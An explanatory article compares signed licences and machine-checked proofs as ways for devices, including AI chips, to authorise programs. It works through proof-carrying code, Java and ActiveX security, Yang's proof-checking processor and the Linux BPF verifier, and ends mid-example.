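# Licences or proofs: two ways to control which AI and other programs a device may run

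## How a device can decide whether a program may run

Many computing devices run only programs that somebody has permitted. An iPhone starts only an operating system that Apple has signed, and recent data-centre chips from NVIDIA check their own built-in software before running it. Authorisation is a device's decision, made before or while a program runs, to allow that program.

A device can decide whether a program may run by checking a licence or a proof. A licence is a digitally signed statement, from an authority the device trusts, that a named program, device or user may do something, often until a set date or up to a set amount. A proof is a formal argument that the program obeys a stated rule, which the device checks for itself. Signatures are common in commercial products, while proofs have mostly stayed in research. Both now matter to AI policy because some researchers want such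 checks in the chips that train and run AI systems. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urged the US government to fund work on these checks, partly to make smuggled chips less valuable.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A program is a file, and a hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's standard for signatures, lists two properties that a hash function is expected to have: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, or two different inputs that produce the same hash. Altering a program's file will therefore, in practice, change its hash, so the hash can stand in for the whole program.

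A digital signature is data that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. RSA, the oldest of the three schemes in the standard, shows how the two keys fit together. The public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the secret key is a third number, *d*. To sign a hash *h*, the signer computes *s* = *h*ᵈ mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *h*ᵈ by *n*. To check the signature, anyone computes *s*ᵉ mod *n* and sees whether the answer is *h*. With the toy values *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a hash of 4 has the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and 16³ mod 33 gives back 4. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out *d*. Real values of *n* run to hundreds of digits, and no known method factors them in practice on an ordinary computer. (Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it, and NIST does not expect the standard's algorithms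 to withstand a large quantum computer.)

Checking a signature does not show who owns the key, because anyone can make a matching pair of keys. In NIST's example, a stranger signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. To solve this problem, a certificate ties a public key, program or model to an identity or a property in a signed statement. The body whose key signs licences or certificates is called the issuer, and a device that accepts them is accepting the issuer's judgement.

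Issuers can form a chain, in which one issuer signs a certificate for another, which then signs certificates for developers. A device that stores only the first issuer's public key can therefore check programs from developers the device's maker has never heard of. The IETF's *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, an internet standard, defines the format of the certificates and the procedure for checking a chain.

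### Checking a signed program

In an invented example, a small controller drives two motors, A and B, which raise and lower a sluice gate through the same gear. If both have power at once, the gear breaks. A developer has written a new program for the controller, whose maker allows only signed programs. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) divides the work among a developer, a signer and a verifier. Here, the verifier is the controller.

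1. The developer submits the finished program. The signer confirms the developer's identity and authority, and may also inspect the code.
2. The signer hashes the program, signs the hash with the secret key, and sends out the program, the signature and a certificate together.
3. The controller computes the hash of the file it has received.
4. Using the issuer's public key, which the maker installed at the factory, the controller checks the certificate. It also confirms that the certificate has not expired and does not appear on a list of withdrawn ones.
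5. The controller takes the signer's public key from the certificate and checks the signature against the hash. If they match, the program runs.

The signature check shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, and that the holder of a particular key approved it. It doesn't show that the program will run the motors safely. The program may well be safe if the signer tested it properly, but a faulty program that has been signed passes the same check. Cooper and colleagues list other ways the scheme can fail even though the signature is valid: a thief takes the signing key, an authority issues a certificate it should not have issued, or the signer approves malicious code.

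### Specifications, proofs and proof checkers

A proof about the motors requires a specification, which is an exact formal statement of the rule that a program must obey. Let *a* be 1 when motor A has power and 0 when it does not, and define *b* the same way for motor B. The specification is that *a* × *b* = 0 at every moment.

The program responds to three commands:

- "Run A" sets *b* to 0, then sets *a* to 1.
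- "Run B" sets *a* to 0, then sets *b* to 1.
- "Stop" sets *a* to 0, then sets *b* to 0.

The proof shows that the rule holds at the start and that no instruction can break it. Both values are 0 when the controller powers up, so their product is 0. An instruction that sets either value to 0 leaves the product at 0. Only two instructions set a value to 1, and each comes immediately after an instruction that sets the other value to 0. The rule therefore holds for every possible sequence of commands, which testing individual sequences could not establish. The proof assumes that the controller finishes one command before it starts the next. Otherwise, "Run B" could interrupt "Run A" halfway through and leave both motors on, so the formal model must include this assumption.

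A proof checker is a small program or circuit that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows, without having to find the proof. Here it has six instructions to check. Suppose the developer had swapped the two instructions in "Run A", so that A gets power just before B loses it. Both would have power for only one instruction, and a human tester could easily miss the fault. The checker would catch it, because the proof must show that *b* is 0 at "set *a* to 1", and nothing earlier establishes that, so the controller would refuse to run the program.

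If the correct program passes, the controller can rule out one specific behaviour without needing to know who wrote the program. But the guarantee covers only what the specification states. A program that never turns on either motor satisfies the rule, and so does one that runs motor A until it burns out. The rule also doesn't account for the fact that a motor may keep turning for a second after it loses power, which might be enough to break the gear.

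Checking a proof is easier than finding one because the checker only compares each written step with a fixed set of logical rules, whereas whoever looks for a proof has to choose the steps, and no general recipe exists for choosing them. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces this limit to the logicians Gödel, Church and Turing, whose results rule out a mechanical procedure that settles every statement.

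Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much harder it can be to find a proof than to check one. Mathematicians looked for a proof for more than 350 years, and by Anthropic's account, people produced 621 wrong ones in the first year of a prize announced in 1908. The mathematician Andrew Wiles published a correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude took 11 days to write a version for Lean, a language and proof checker for mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, that version runs to about 13 million lines, and a machine with 96 processor cores can build it from scratch in 5 hours and 52 minutes. This takes a lot of computing but no mathematical insight. Checking a proof about two motors would take a tiny fraction of a second.

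Most software was written without proofs because writing them by hand took too much work. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) argues that AI is removing this obstacle. If so, the hard part will be deciding what to prove, as *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025) forecasts.

### Signed drivers against proofs: an exchange from 2001

In September 2001 Pål Halvorsen asked the developers of NetBSD, a free operating system, whether any mechanism could verify that "loadable kernel modules" were safe. A module is code that is added to the kernel, the core of an operating system, while it runs, and has the same powers. The programmer Lennart Augustsson (2001), in *Re: LKM*, replied that such techniques existed, though not in NetBSD. He described proof-carrying code, a program delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification.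 Necula and Lee (1996) had applied this technique to kernels in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*.

Hubert Feyrer asked whether this was similar to the driver signing in Windows XP. Steven Bellovin, then at AT&T's research laboratory, answered in *Re: LKM* (2001) that signing shows at most who wrote a driver, not what the driver does. Augustsson said that the user of a signed driver has to trust that the signer is neither lying nor mistaken, while a user who checks a proof has to trust only their own checking. He called proofs "strictly more powerful" but harder to implement. Proofs do reduce the number of people the user must trust, but they cannot cover everything a device might demand. A signer can vouch for a judgement that nobody knows how to formalise, such as that a program is fit for use in a hospital.

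Feyrer thought that analysing a whole program automatically sounded hard. Augustsson replied that the supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, while the user has the easier job of checking it. Bellovin agreed, but added that the user has to verify both that the proof corresponds to the code and that the behaviour it describes is acceptable.

Both conditions matter for the sluice gate. An attacker could attach the valid proof for the correct program to the version with the swapped instructions, so the checker has to work from the instructions that will actually run. A supplier could also send a valid proof of an irrelevant property, such as that the program never uses more than a kilobyte of memory. The controller can guard against this by storing the specification and accepting only proofs that the program meets it. Someone still has to choose that specification, and everyone who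 relies on the controller depends on that choice. Anthropic faced the same issue with Fermat's theorem and used a separate tool to confirm that the statement Claude had proved was exactly the one in a reference file.

Another participant asked whether verifying machine code runs into the halting problem, Turing's result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Augustsson conceded that in the worst case a proof might be hard to find, but said that the supplier writes both the code and the proof, and can keep to code that is easy to prove things about. The drawback is that the device rejects some harmless programs only because they arrive without a proof.

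Two weeks later a contributor who signed as der Mouse (2001), in *Re: LKM*, made an objection that has held up better. Any proof would first need a formal definition of "system integrity", which he thought was a matter of opinion. A module that can delete files might destroy an essential program, but the system's ordinary delete function can do the same. He also suspected that hardly any modules were both provably safe and useful. The objection is strong against a rule like "does no harm" but weak against one like *a* × *b* = 0, so its force depends on how narrow a rule people will accept.

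Augustsson's remaining item of trust, the user's own checking, is also significant. In July 2026 Lean (2026) released a fix for an error that let a malicious program trick its core checker into accepting any theorem, and six days later it fixed another error. An independent checker, nanoda, did not share the second error, but the programmer Ramana Kumar showed that a single crafted proof could exploit both that error and an unrelated one in nanoda. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean 4.33.1 to accept a sham proof a few lines long through a fault outside the core checker. Lean's logical definition of a text-cutting function and the compiled version gave different answers. The sham proof could exploit this because it used an option that makes Lean trust its compiler as well.

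An error of this sort is as bad as a stolen signing key for a device that accepts programs from hostile suppliers. The remedy is to keep the trusted part small. A checker for a few fixed rules about motors can be far simpler than Lean, which must handle all of mathematics.

### Roots of trust, attestation and revocation

An attacker who can replace the stored public key or the proof checker can make a device accept anything, so some part of the device must be impossible to alter. A root of trust is the keys and circuits fixed in a device that all its later security checks depend on. One definition in NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes one in use. The chip factory permanently writes a small program, the Boot ROM, into the chip, along with Apple's root public key. When the phone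 starts, the Boot ROM checks Apple's signature on the next program, iBoot, and iBoot then checks the kernel.

Remote attestation is a report, signed with a device's own key, that shows an outsider which hardware and software the device is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a scheme in which the device sends evidence about itself to a verifier, which compares it with a policy and passes the result to whoever has to decide whether to deal with the device. A manufacturer might, for example, release the key to an encrypted AI model only to devices that pass. Attestation lets others refuse to deal with a device, but it does not by itself block anything on the device.

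Revocation is the withdrawal of permission already given, and it comes in three kinds:

- By list. The issuer publishes the certificates or programs it no longer accepts. A device that never receives the list goes on accepting them.
- By expiry. Permission lapses unless the issuer renews it. The device needs no message, but it does need a clock or a meter that its owner cannot tamper with. Offline licensing, a proposal for AI chips that CNAS describes, relies on expiry.
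- By a change of rule. The device receives a new specification, and every program has to meet it. If the sluice controller began to demand a two-second pause between motors, it would refuse today's program without anyone having to name it. As with a list, the update has to reach the device.

### Four questions to ask of any mechanism

Real systems mix these parts in different ways, and four questions bring out the differences that matter.

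- Who must be trusted? The candidates include the signer, the author of the specification, the people who built the checker and the factory that made the chip.
- How can someone withdraw permission, and what happens on a device that is offline or whose owner resists?
- Which rules can the mechanism express? An issuer can attach a signature to any judgement at all, while a proof needs a rule that somebody has managed to write down exactly.
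- Who could make device makers adopt it? A company can decide for its own products, but a government has to find a law, a purchasing condition or an export rule that reaches the manufacturer.

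## Proof-carrying code and a processor that checks proofs

Proof-carrying code was five years old when Augustsson described it to the NetBSD developers. George Necula and Peter Lee had built a working version at Carnegie Mellon University. They wanted a kernel to run machine code from an untrusted source at full speed, without requiring a signature or checking each step as the code ran.

### How the method works

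The host, such as a kernel, and the supplier of the program divide the work.

1. The host publishes a safety policy. It contains the logical rules that proofs may use, a precondition (the facts that the host guarantees whenever it calls the program), and a procedure that turns any program into a formula. If the formula is true, the program never breaks the policy.
2. The supplier writes the program and runs the procedure on it to get the formula.
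3. The supplier proves the formula, by any means available, and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The host runs the procedure again on the code it has received and checks that the attached proof really proves the resulting formula. If it does, the host can run the program as often as it likes with no further checks.

The host works out the formula itself, so a proof written for another program normally fails. If an altered program still passes the check, it obeys the policy.

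The host's owner has to trust the policy, the procedure and the proof checker. Necula and Lee kept the checker to about five pages of C and pointed out that a programmer who distrusted it could easily write another.

### A seven-instruction example

Necula and Lee illustrated the method with a table inside a kernel. Each user process has one entry in the table, made up of two words of memory: a tag and a data word. A process may read both words of its own entry, but it may change only the data word, and only if the tag is not 0.

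Let *a* be the address of the tag, so that the data word is at *a* + 8. The kernel's precondition guarantees that:

- the program may read address *a* and address *a* + 8;
- if the tag is not 0, the program may write to address *a* + 8.

A supplier wants to add 1 to the data word whenever the policy allows it. The program starts with *a* in register r0, and uses two more registers, r1 and r2:

1. Put *a* + 8 in r1.
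2. Load the data word, from address *a* + 8, into r0.
3. Load the tag, from address r1 − 8, into r2.
4. Add 1 to r0.
5. If r2 is 0, jump to instruction 7.
6. Store r0 at the address in r1.
7. Return.

The procedure builds the formula by working backwards from the end. Instruction 6 is safe only if the program may write to the address in r1. Instruction 5 weakens that demand, because the program reaches instruction 6 only when r2 is not 0. Instruction 4 adds no demand. Instruction 3 adds the demand that the program may read r1 − 8, and shows that r2 holds whatever is stored there. Instruction 2 adds the demand that it may read *a* + 8, and instruction 1 shows that r1 is *a* + 8. The finished formula therefore states that, whenever the precondition holds:

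- the program may read *a* + 8;
- it may read *a* + 8 − 8;
- if the word at *a* + 8 − 8 is not 0, it may write to *a* + 8.

The proof needs one arithmetic fact, that *a* + 8 − 8 = *a*. Processor arithmetic wraps round at 2⁶⁴, so this holds only if *a* fits in a register, which the full precondition also guarantees. Each line then follows directly from the kernel's guarantees. The 1996 checker confirmed the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

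If the supplier left out instruction 5, the last line would state unconditionally that the program may write to *a* + 8. The kernel guarantees that permission only when the tag is not 0, so the supplier could not prove the formula and the kernel would refuse the program.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that inspect each packet arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, where a faulty one could do great damage. The policy let a filter read the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also banned backward jumps, so no filter could run forever.

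They wrote four filters by hand in the machine language of the DEC Alpha, a processor of the time:

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

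The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee used a theorem prover they called a toy, which found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds once they had added some facts about arithmetic to it.

They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network and compared them with three other ways of protecting the kernel. BPF, the ancestor of today's Linux kernel extensions, interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. Software fault isolation inserted checks into the machine code. Modula-3 was a programming language whose trusted compiler kept programs within safe bounds. The speed advantage over Modula-3 comes from Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), and the other figures come from the first paper. The last column shows how many packets the TCP filter had to process before its greater speed made up for the time spent checking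 its proof.

| Alternative | Speed of the proof-carrying filters | Packets to break even |
|---|---|---|
| BPF | About 10 times as fast | 1,200 |
| Modula-3 | About twice as fast | 10,500 |
| Software fault isolation | About 25% faster | 28,000 |

The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even in the slowest of these cases, the faster filter made up for the time spent checking its proof in under half a minute. The comparison with BPF overstates the benefit of proofs, since much of BPF's running time went on interpreting the filter, which a compiler could have avoided. The 25% figure is probably a better guide to how much time a proof saves by making run-time checks unnecessary.

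Signatures, like proofs, add no overhead once a program is running. Necula and Lee did not build a signing version, but they expected that one would check programs faster than the proof version and prepare them much faster. They objected to signing because it shows only where a program came from. Bellovin later made the same argument to the NetBSD developers.

The filters were also unusually easy to prove things about because none contained a loop. When Necula and Lee tried a 39-instruction routine with a loop, they had to write its invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, by hand. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they called finding invariants the main obstacle to automatic proofs. They also warned that proofs can, in principle, grow exponentially with the size of the program. Necula doubted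 that the approach would scale to realistic programs unless compilers produced the proofs as they translated the code.

### Java applets and ActiveX controls

Meanwhile, browsers began to run programs from strangers' web pages. Two rival systems protected users in different ways. Java applets, which arrived in 1996, came as bytecode, an intermediate code that the browser checked before running. ActiveX controls, which Microsoft introduced the same year, were usually ordinary machine code with a signature.

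Java used a check related to proof-carrying code. A verifier in the browser confirmed that the bytecode used each piece of data according to its type, so that a program could not, for instance, treat a number as a memory address. The Security Manager then restricted what the applet could do while it ran. Race (2025) recalls in *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* that, by default, an applet could not access local files or connect to any computer except the one it came from. Java's types were too crude to express a rule like the one about the tag and the data word, and the browser still had to check array accesses at run time.

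Full-size Java inferred a program's types without an attached proof. A version for small devices is closer to Necula and Lee's design, because a tool adds notes about types to the program in advance and the device only confirms them in a single pass. Oracle, which now owns Java, says a typical checker of this kind is about ten kilobytes.

ActiveX had no such check. Microsoft's signing system, Authenticode, let the user see who had published a control and whether anyone had altered it. A control either ran with full permissions or did not run at all (Hopwood, 1997, *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security*).

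In June 1996 the programmer Fred McLain published a control called Exploder, which shut down Windows 95 and switched off the computer. By late August he had signed it with a certificate from VeriSign, a company that sold them. In *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996), Microsoft conceded that Authenticode does not verify that software is free of bugs or malicious intent, but argued that users could now identify the publisher and hold him to account. Identifying the publisher is useful, but only after the damage is done, and a hostile control could erase the evidence of who had signed it.

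VeriSign eventually revoked McLain's certificate, the first it had withdrawn without the holder's consent. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, this made little difference to people using Internet Explorer 3.0, because that version could not check whether a certificate had been revoked. Microsoft added this check in version 3.0.1.

The problem returned in 2001, when VeriSign issued two certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to an impostor. VeriSign put both on its revocation list, but its certificates did not state where browsers could find the list. As *Erroneous VeriSign-Issued Digital Certificates Pose Spoofing Hazard* (2001) explains, Microsoft had to write an update for every version of Windows released since 1995 to put a copy of the list on users' machines.

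Software from an honest signer could also be misused. Hopwood examined IntraApp, a signed control for company networks that let users start programs by clicking icons. It took its list of programs from a file named by the web page. Although the signature was genuine and the control worked as its author intended, an attacker could put it on a public page, supply a different list, and show the user a harmless-looking icon.

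Java mostly failed in a different way. In *Java Security* (1996), Dean, Felten and Wallach found a significant number of flaws in the language and the browsers that ran it. In lecture slides of the same title, Felten said the risk with Java was that hostile code would break out, while the risk with ActiveX was that users would trust too many programs. Attackers were still finding ways out of Java in 2013. That January, CISA's *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability*, a US government alert, described a flaw that let an applet give itself permission to run any code, and advised people to consider turning Java off in their browsers.

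A year later Oracle added licences to the checks. From January 2014 every applet, even an applet that asked for no special permissions, needed a signature from a trusted authority, according to Oracle's *Java Content in the Browser*. One aim was to stop attackers from reusing an applet with permissions its author had not chosen.

Both systems are now largely gone. Microsoft left ActiveX out of its Edge browser in 2015 because newer web standards had made it much less necessary, according to Microsoft's *A break from the past, part 2* (2015). ActiveX remains in Office, but Microsoft has turned it off by default. Browsers stopped supporting the plug-in that ran applets, and Oracle removed the last of the applet code from the version of Java released in March 2026.

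Both disappeared because the web outgrew them, so their disappearance is little evidence of which method was better. Their failures are more informative. Oracle could repair a hole in Java's defences with an update because the hole was a departure from the design, whereas Exploder and IntraApp did only what ActiveX's design allowed. But the size of the trusted part also matters, and Java's was large. Its safety depended on a verifier, a Security Manager and a large library all being correct, which is far more code to trust than a proof checker's five pages of C.

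### Yang's proof-checking processor

In *How to build DRM you can trust* (2012), Edward Z. Yang proposed building the proof checker into a processor. DRM, or digital rights management, is technology that limits what people can do with things they have bought. Yang disliked existing DRM. The writer Cory Doctorow was warning of a war on general-purpose computers, and Yang feared that processors that accepted only signed code would become the norm. He wanted industry to pay for research into an alternative.

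Yang's processor would contain a proof checker and a fixed set of theorems. These theorems are specifications, in the sense used for the sluice gate, that every program must meet. A program would run only if it came with a valid proof of all of them, and it would then run directly on the hardware, without supervising software. Yang acknowledged that the technology was not ready, and he set aside how a user could trust the chip itself.

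Such a processor could not stop people copying films, since anyone can point a camera at a screen. Yang thought it would be useful in machines that act on the world, such as cars, radios, 3D printers and machines that synthesise biological material. Nobody can write a theorem that means "this is good car software", so he suggested partial specifications. One might require the steering to respond within a set number of milliseconds, and another might forbid the navigation software to send the car's location over the public internet. If a rule was too complicated to reason about in a proof, a separate chip could give a yes-or-no answer, and the proof would only need to show that the program queries the chip and follows its answer.

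Yang's case that this is better than signing runs as follows:

1. Powerful bodies will want to control what some machines can run, and will find a way to do it.
2. A signing scheme admits only the programs that the holder of the key has approved. Owners cannot run their own software, however harmless it is.
3. A proof scheme admits any program that comes with a proof of the theorems, whoever wrote it.
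4. The theorems are public, so anyone can study them and write software that complies.
5. For the same restriction, then, owners keep more freedom under a proof scheme.

Simon Farnsworth, a reader, pointed out another difference in a comment on the essay. A signing scheme breaks if users learn the secret key, because anyone who has it can approve code, including malicious programs. Users of a proof scheme can safely know everything about how it approves code, because learning the theorems only lets them write programs that obey those theorems.

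The argument has a gap between its third and fifth steps. Yang's processor would have to refuse a harmless program that lacks a proof, while a key holder could test and sign the same program. Whether owners end up with more choice depends on what the theorems require and how hard a proof is to produce, both of which worried Yang.

A firm might write specifications that only its own program could satisfy. Yang hoped that this would be rare, because complicated specifications are hard to prove things about, and that any back door a firm left for its own code would also admit everyone else's. He was too optimistic about the back door, because a firm could adopt the theorem "this program's hash equals the following value". Its own program would pass, and nobody could feasibly write another that did. The processor would then check proofs but still run only one firm's software. Owners would gain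 a public theorem, from which a customer or a regulator could see what the firm had done.

The other worry was that only rich companies could afford to produce proofs. Yang said that nobody had data on this, but he hoped that programming languages that generate proofs automatically and determined open-source programmers would help. AI can now write proofs as long as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, Yang's sample theorem, so small developers may soon be able to buy proofs about ordinary programs cheaply. However, a firm that writes the theorems could still make them expensive to satisfy.

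Another reader, Andrew Martin, objected to Yang's description of the alternative, "trusted computing", as a regime in which a corporation's key controls what runs. He said the specifications of the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the security chips in most laptops, are deliberately open and contain no global secret. He also said Linux had the most advanced support for those chips. He added that some narrower designs are closed, but open ones tend to win. He saw proof-carrying code as a welcome extension to the chips rather than a competitor.

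Martin was right about the specifications, and his point narrows Yang's claim. A device that checks proofs gives its owner more freedom than one locked to a single company's key, but not more than an open computer that runs anything and only reports what it is running. Martin's forecast was less accurate, since the iPhone is closed and enormously successful.

### Who chooses the theorems

Neither Necula and Lee's kernel nor Yang's processor needs an authority to approve individual programs, but somebody still has to write the rules. Necula and Lee left that to the operating system's designer, which raised few difficulties because the policy protected the machine it ran on. Yang's rules would often protect other people from the machine's owner. The owner of a 3D printer, for example, has no reason to require proof that a program will not print forged parts, so a manufacturer or a government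 would have to impose that rule.

One anonymous comment on Yang's essay reads, in full, "Not buying that hardware, duh." If enough customers agreed, no manufacturer would build the processor voluntarily. The similar rule that Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro later proposed for AI chips has the same problem.

A rule-setter must state its rule in advance, in public and for everyone, so unlike a signer it cannot quietly turn away a program because it comes from a competitor or a critic. But a rule-setter's mistake can let in more bad programs than a signer's, because a theorem with a loophole admits every program that exploits it, not just one misjudged program. Yang recognised this danger, noting that a criminal can keep to the letter of a law and that a computer has no judge to consider the law's spirit.

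Someone also has to choose the logic. Necula wrote that if proof-carrying code were to spread to uses such as applets, all the checkers would have to adopt the same logic, which in practice means a standards body would choose it. He and Lee also suggested loosening central control by letting a supplier propose its own policy, which the host would accept after establishing that it implied some basic notion of safety. The central authority would then have to write only the basic policy.

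### Withdrawing permission

Nobody can revoke a proof, whereas VeriSign could revoke McLain's certificate by putting it on a list. A proof also does not expire, so a program that met the theorems last year still meets them today, even if people have since learned that it is dangerous.

A rule-setter could try to ban the program by requiring proof of a new theorem, that a program's hash does not equal a certain value. The supplier could easily evade this ban by adding an instruction that does nothing, which changes the hash, and attaching a slightly altered proof. A ban on a single program is much harder to evade under a signing scheme, because the altered version has no signature and the device refuses it by default.

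The effective remedy is to change the theorems so that they exclude the dangerous behaviour. This blocks every variant at once, including ones nobody has found. But every other supplier then has to prove its programs against the new theorems, and until it does, the device will refuse even harmless software that already complies. If the fault is in the checker rather than the theorems, the device has to check everything again.

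The separate chip that Yang proposed for complicated rules could allow more selective control, since a theorem could require each program to get the chip's permission. But Yang wanted the chip to have no network connection, so that it could not send out information about the owner. Without a connection, the chip also cannot download a new list of banned programs.

The device also needs a way to tell a genuine update to its theorems from one forged by its owner or an attacker. A proof cannot establish this, because it depends on who has the right to set the rules. The obvious solution is for the rule-setter to sign the update, but that again requires a secret key, which Farnsworth had been glad to avoid. Anyone who steals the key can replace the theorems with one that every program satisfies.

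## Linux kernel extensions: checked by a verifier, and now also signed

Linux, the kernel inside most servers and every Android phone, lets administrators add small programs to it while it is running. The mechanism is called BPF, short for Berkeley Packet Filter, after the filtering system it grew out of, which Necula and Lee used as a comparison. *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, by Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, describes BPF as the de facto way to extend Linux. Its uses include distributing traffic between servers, blocking attacks, controlling access and tracing faults.

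A BPF program arrives without a proof, so a part of the kernel called the verifier analyses it and tries to establish that it is safe before it can run. If the verifier succeeds, the kernel translates the program into machine code, which runs as fast as the rest of the kernel. Suppliers do less work than under proof-carrying code, but the kernel does much more, because it has to find an argument that the program is safe as well as check it. This extra work causes most of BPF's difficulties.

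### How the verifier follows a program

Most of the verifier's rules protect the kernel. A program must finish, access only the memory it may use, and avoid undefined arithmetic. It must also call kernel functions correctly and release anything it takes, such as a lock.

A tester runs a program on particular inputs, whereas the verifier works with every value that a register might hold. Take a program with four instructions:

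1. Load one byte from a network packet into register r1.
2. If r1 is greater than 3, jump to instruction 4.
3. Read entry r1 of a table whose entries are numbered 0 to 3.
4. Return.

After instruction 1, the verifier records that r1 is between 0 and 255. At instruction 2, it splits the analysis into two paths. If r1 is between 4 and 255, the program jumps to the end. If r1 is between 0 and 3, the program continues to the read, which stays inside the table. Both paths are safe, so the kernel accepts the program. Without instruction 2, r1 could be as high as 255 at the read, and the kernel would reject the program.

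For every instruction, the verifier needs a rule for working out the possible values after it from the possible values before it. For subtraction, if *x* lies between *a* and *b*, and *y* between *c* and *d*, then *x* − *y* lies between *a* − *d* and *b* − *c*. If the result might overflow the register, the verifier records that any value is possible.

The verifier keeps four such ranges for each register, because the same bits can stand for different numbers depending on whether the program treats them as signed or unsigned, and as 32 or 64 bits long. It also records which individual bits have a known value. If the first bit of an unsigned two-bit number is 1, for example, the number must be 2 or 3. After each instruction, the verifier uses the known bits to narrow the ranges and the ranges to work out more bits.

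Following every path separately can take a very long time, so the verifier has to set limits. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, describes how these limits have loosened. Linux 5.2 raised the limit on instructions from 4,096 to 1 million, and Linux 5.3 allowed loops with a bounded number of passes. The verifier still works through a loop pass by pass, so a long loop can exceed the limit.

### Safe programs that the verifier refuses

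Because the verifier works with approximations, it rejects some safe programs. Hao Sun, in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, a proposal to the kernel's developers from November 2025, gave several real cases. In one, a program with a 501-byte table copies the lower half of a number into another register and checks that the copy is at most 499. It then takes the lowest nine bits of the original number and uses them as a position in the table.

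The position can never exceed 499. But in this case the verifier does not connect the two registers, so it does not apply the limit on the copy to the original. It therefore allows for any nine-bit number in the original, up to 511, and rejects the program because 511 is outside the table.

The developer then has to find another way to write the same thing, often by trial and error, because the error message refers to the compiled instructions, not the source code. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Rex*, call this mismatch the "language-verifier gap". In their alternative, which has no verifier, developers write extensions in the safe part of the Rust programming language, and a small amount of supporting code handles what the language cannot guarantee, such as termination. This is easier for developers, but the kernel's safety then depends on the Rust compiler, much as the safety of the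 Modula-3 filters in Necula's experiment depended on the Modula-3 compiler.

### Unsafe programs that it accepts

Wrongly accepting a program is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, since a program that wrongly passes the verifier may be able to take over the kernel. A small mistake in one of the verifier's rules for instructions can be enough to let such a program through.

Shachnai and colleagues give an example with AND, an operation that keeps only the bits that are 1 in both of two numbers. If *x* lies between 142 and 145, and *y* between 13 and 15, the possible results of *x* AND *y* are 0, 1, 12, 13, 14 and 15. An obvious shortcut, trying only the four combinations of lowest and highest values, gives a range of 1 to 14, which misses 0 and 15. A verifier that used this shortcut would let a program use *x* AND *y* as a position in a table numbered 0 to 14, and the program could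 then reach one place past the end.

A rule is sound if its output always includes every result that the real instruction could produce. The same research group, at Rutgers University, built a tool called Agni to check this. It works in three steps:

1. Agni translates the verifier's own C code for each rule into a logical formula.
2. A solver searches for an input on which the real result falls outside the rule's output. If it shows that no such input exists, the rule is sound for every possible input.
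3. If the solver does find one, Agni tries to construct a BPF program that triggers the error.

*Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* reports results for 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19. Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs. Unrelated kernel changes have since fixed all of them. In version 5.19, it found six unsound rules, for the 32-bit and 64-bit forms of AND, OR and XOR. Kernel developers have used Agni to repair such rules. The Rutgers group has also proved that the step in which ranges and bits narrow each other down is sound, and has contributed a more precise rule for multiplication. The old rule discarded all the verifier's information whenever an input might be negative.

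Agni covers only the part of the verifier that tracks values. In July 2026 Kim (2026), in *[RESEND][REGRESSION][SECURITY] bpf, s390* reported that an ordinary user on an IBM mainframe could read and write any part of the kernel's memory. The fault involved both the translation into machine code and the shortcut that lets the verifier skip paths resembling ones it has already checked. By version 6.11 the verifier had grown to more than 22,000 lines, far longer than Necula and Lee's proof checker. A program of that size is hard to get entirely right, and everyone who relies on BPF has to trust it.

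### BCF: asking outside software for a proof

Sun and Zhendong Su designed a way to accept more safe programs without building a much cleverer verifier. They presented BCF, the BPF Certificate Framework, at the operating systems conference SOSP in 2025. The verifier works as before until it reaches an instruction that it cannot show to be safe. Then:

1. The verifier goes back along the path to find the instructions that affect the problem.
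2. It goes through them again, this time writing down the exact calculation instead of a range.
3. From this it derives a condition that, if true, would let it continue. The condition might be that a position stays within a table, or that the program can never take this path.
4. The kernel sends the condition to ordinary software outside the kernel, which looks for a proof.
5. A proof checker in the kernel confirms the proof, and the verifier carries on from where it stopped.

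One of Sun's examples starts with an unknown 32-bit number. The program shifts it so that all 32 bits become copies of the first, which leaves either 0 or −1. It then applies AND with −134, which leaves either 0 or −134. After two tests, the program reaches the next instruction only if the number is negative and equals −136.

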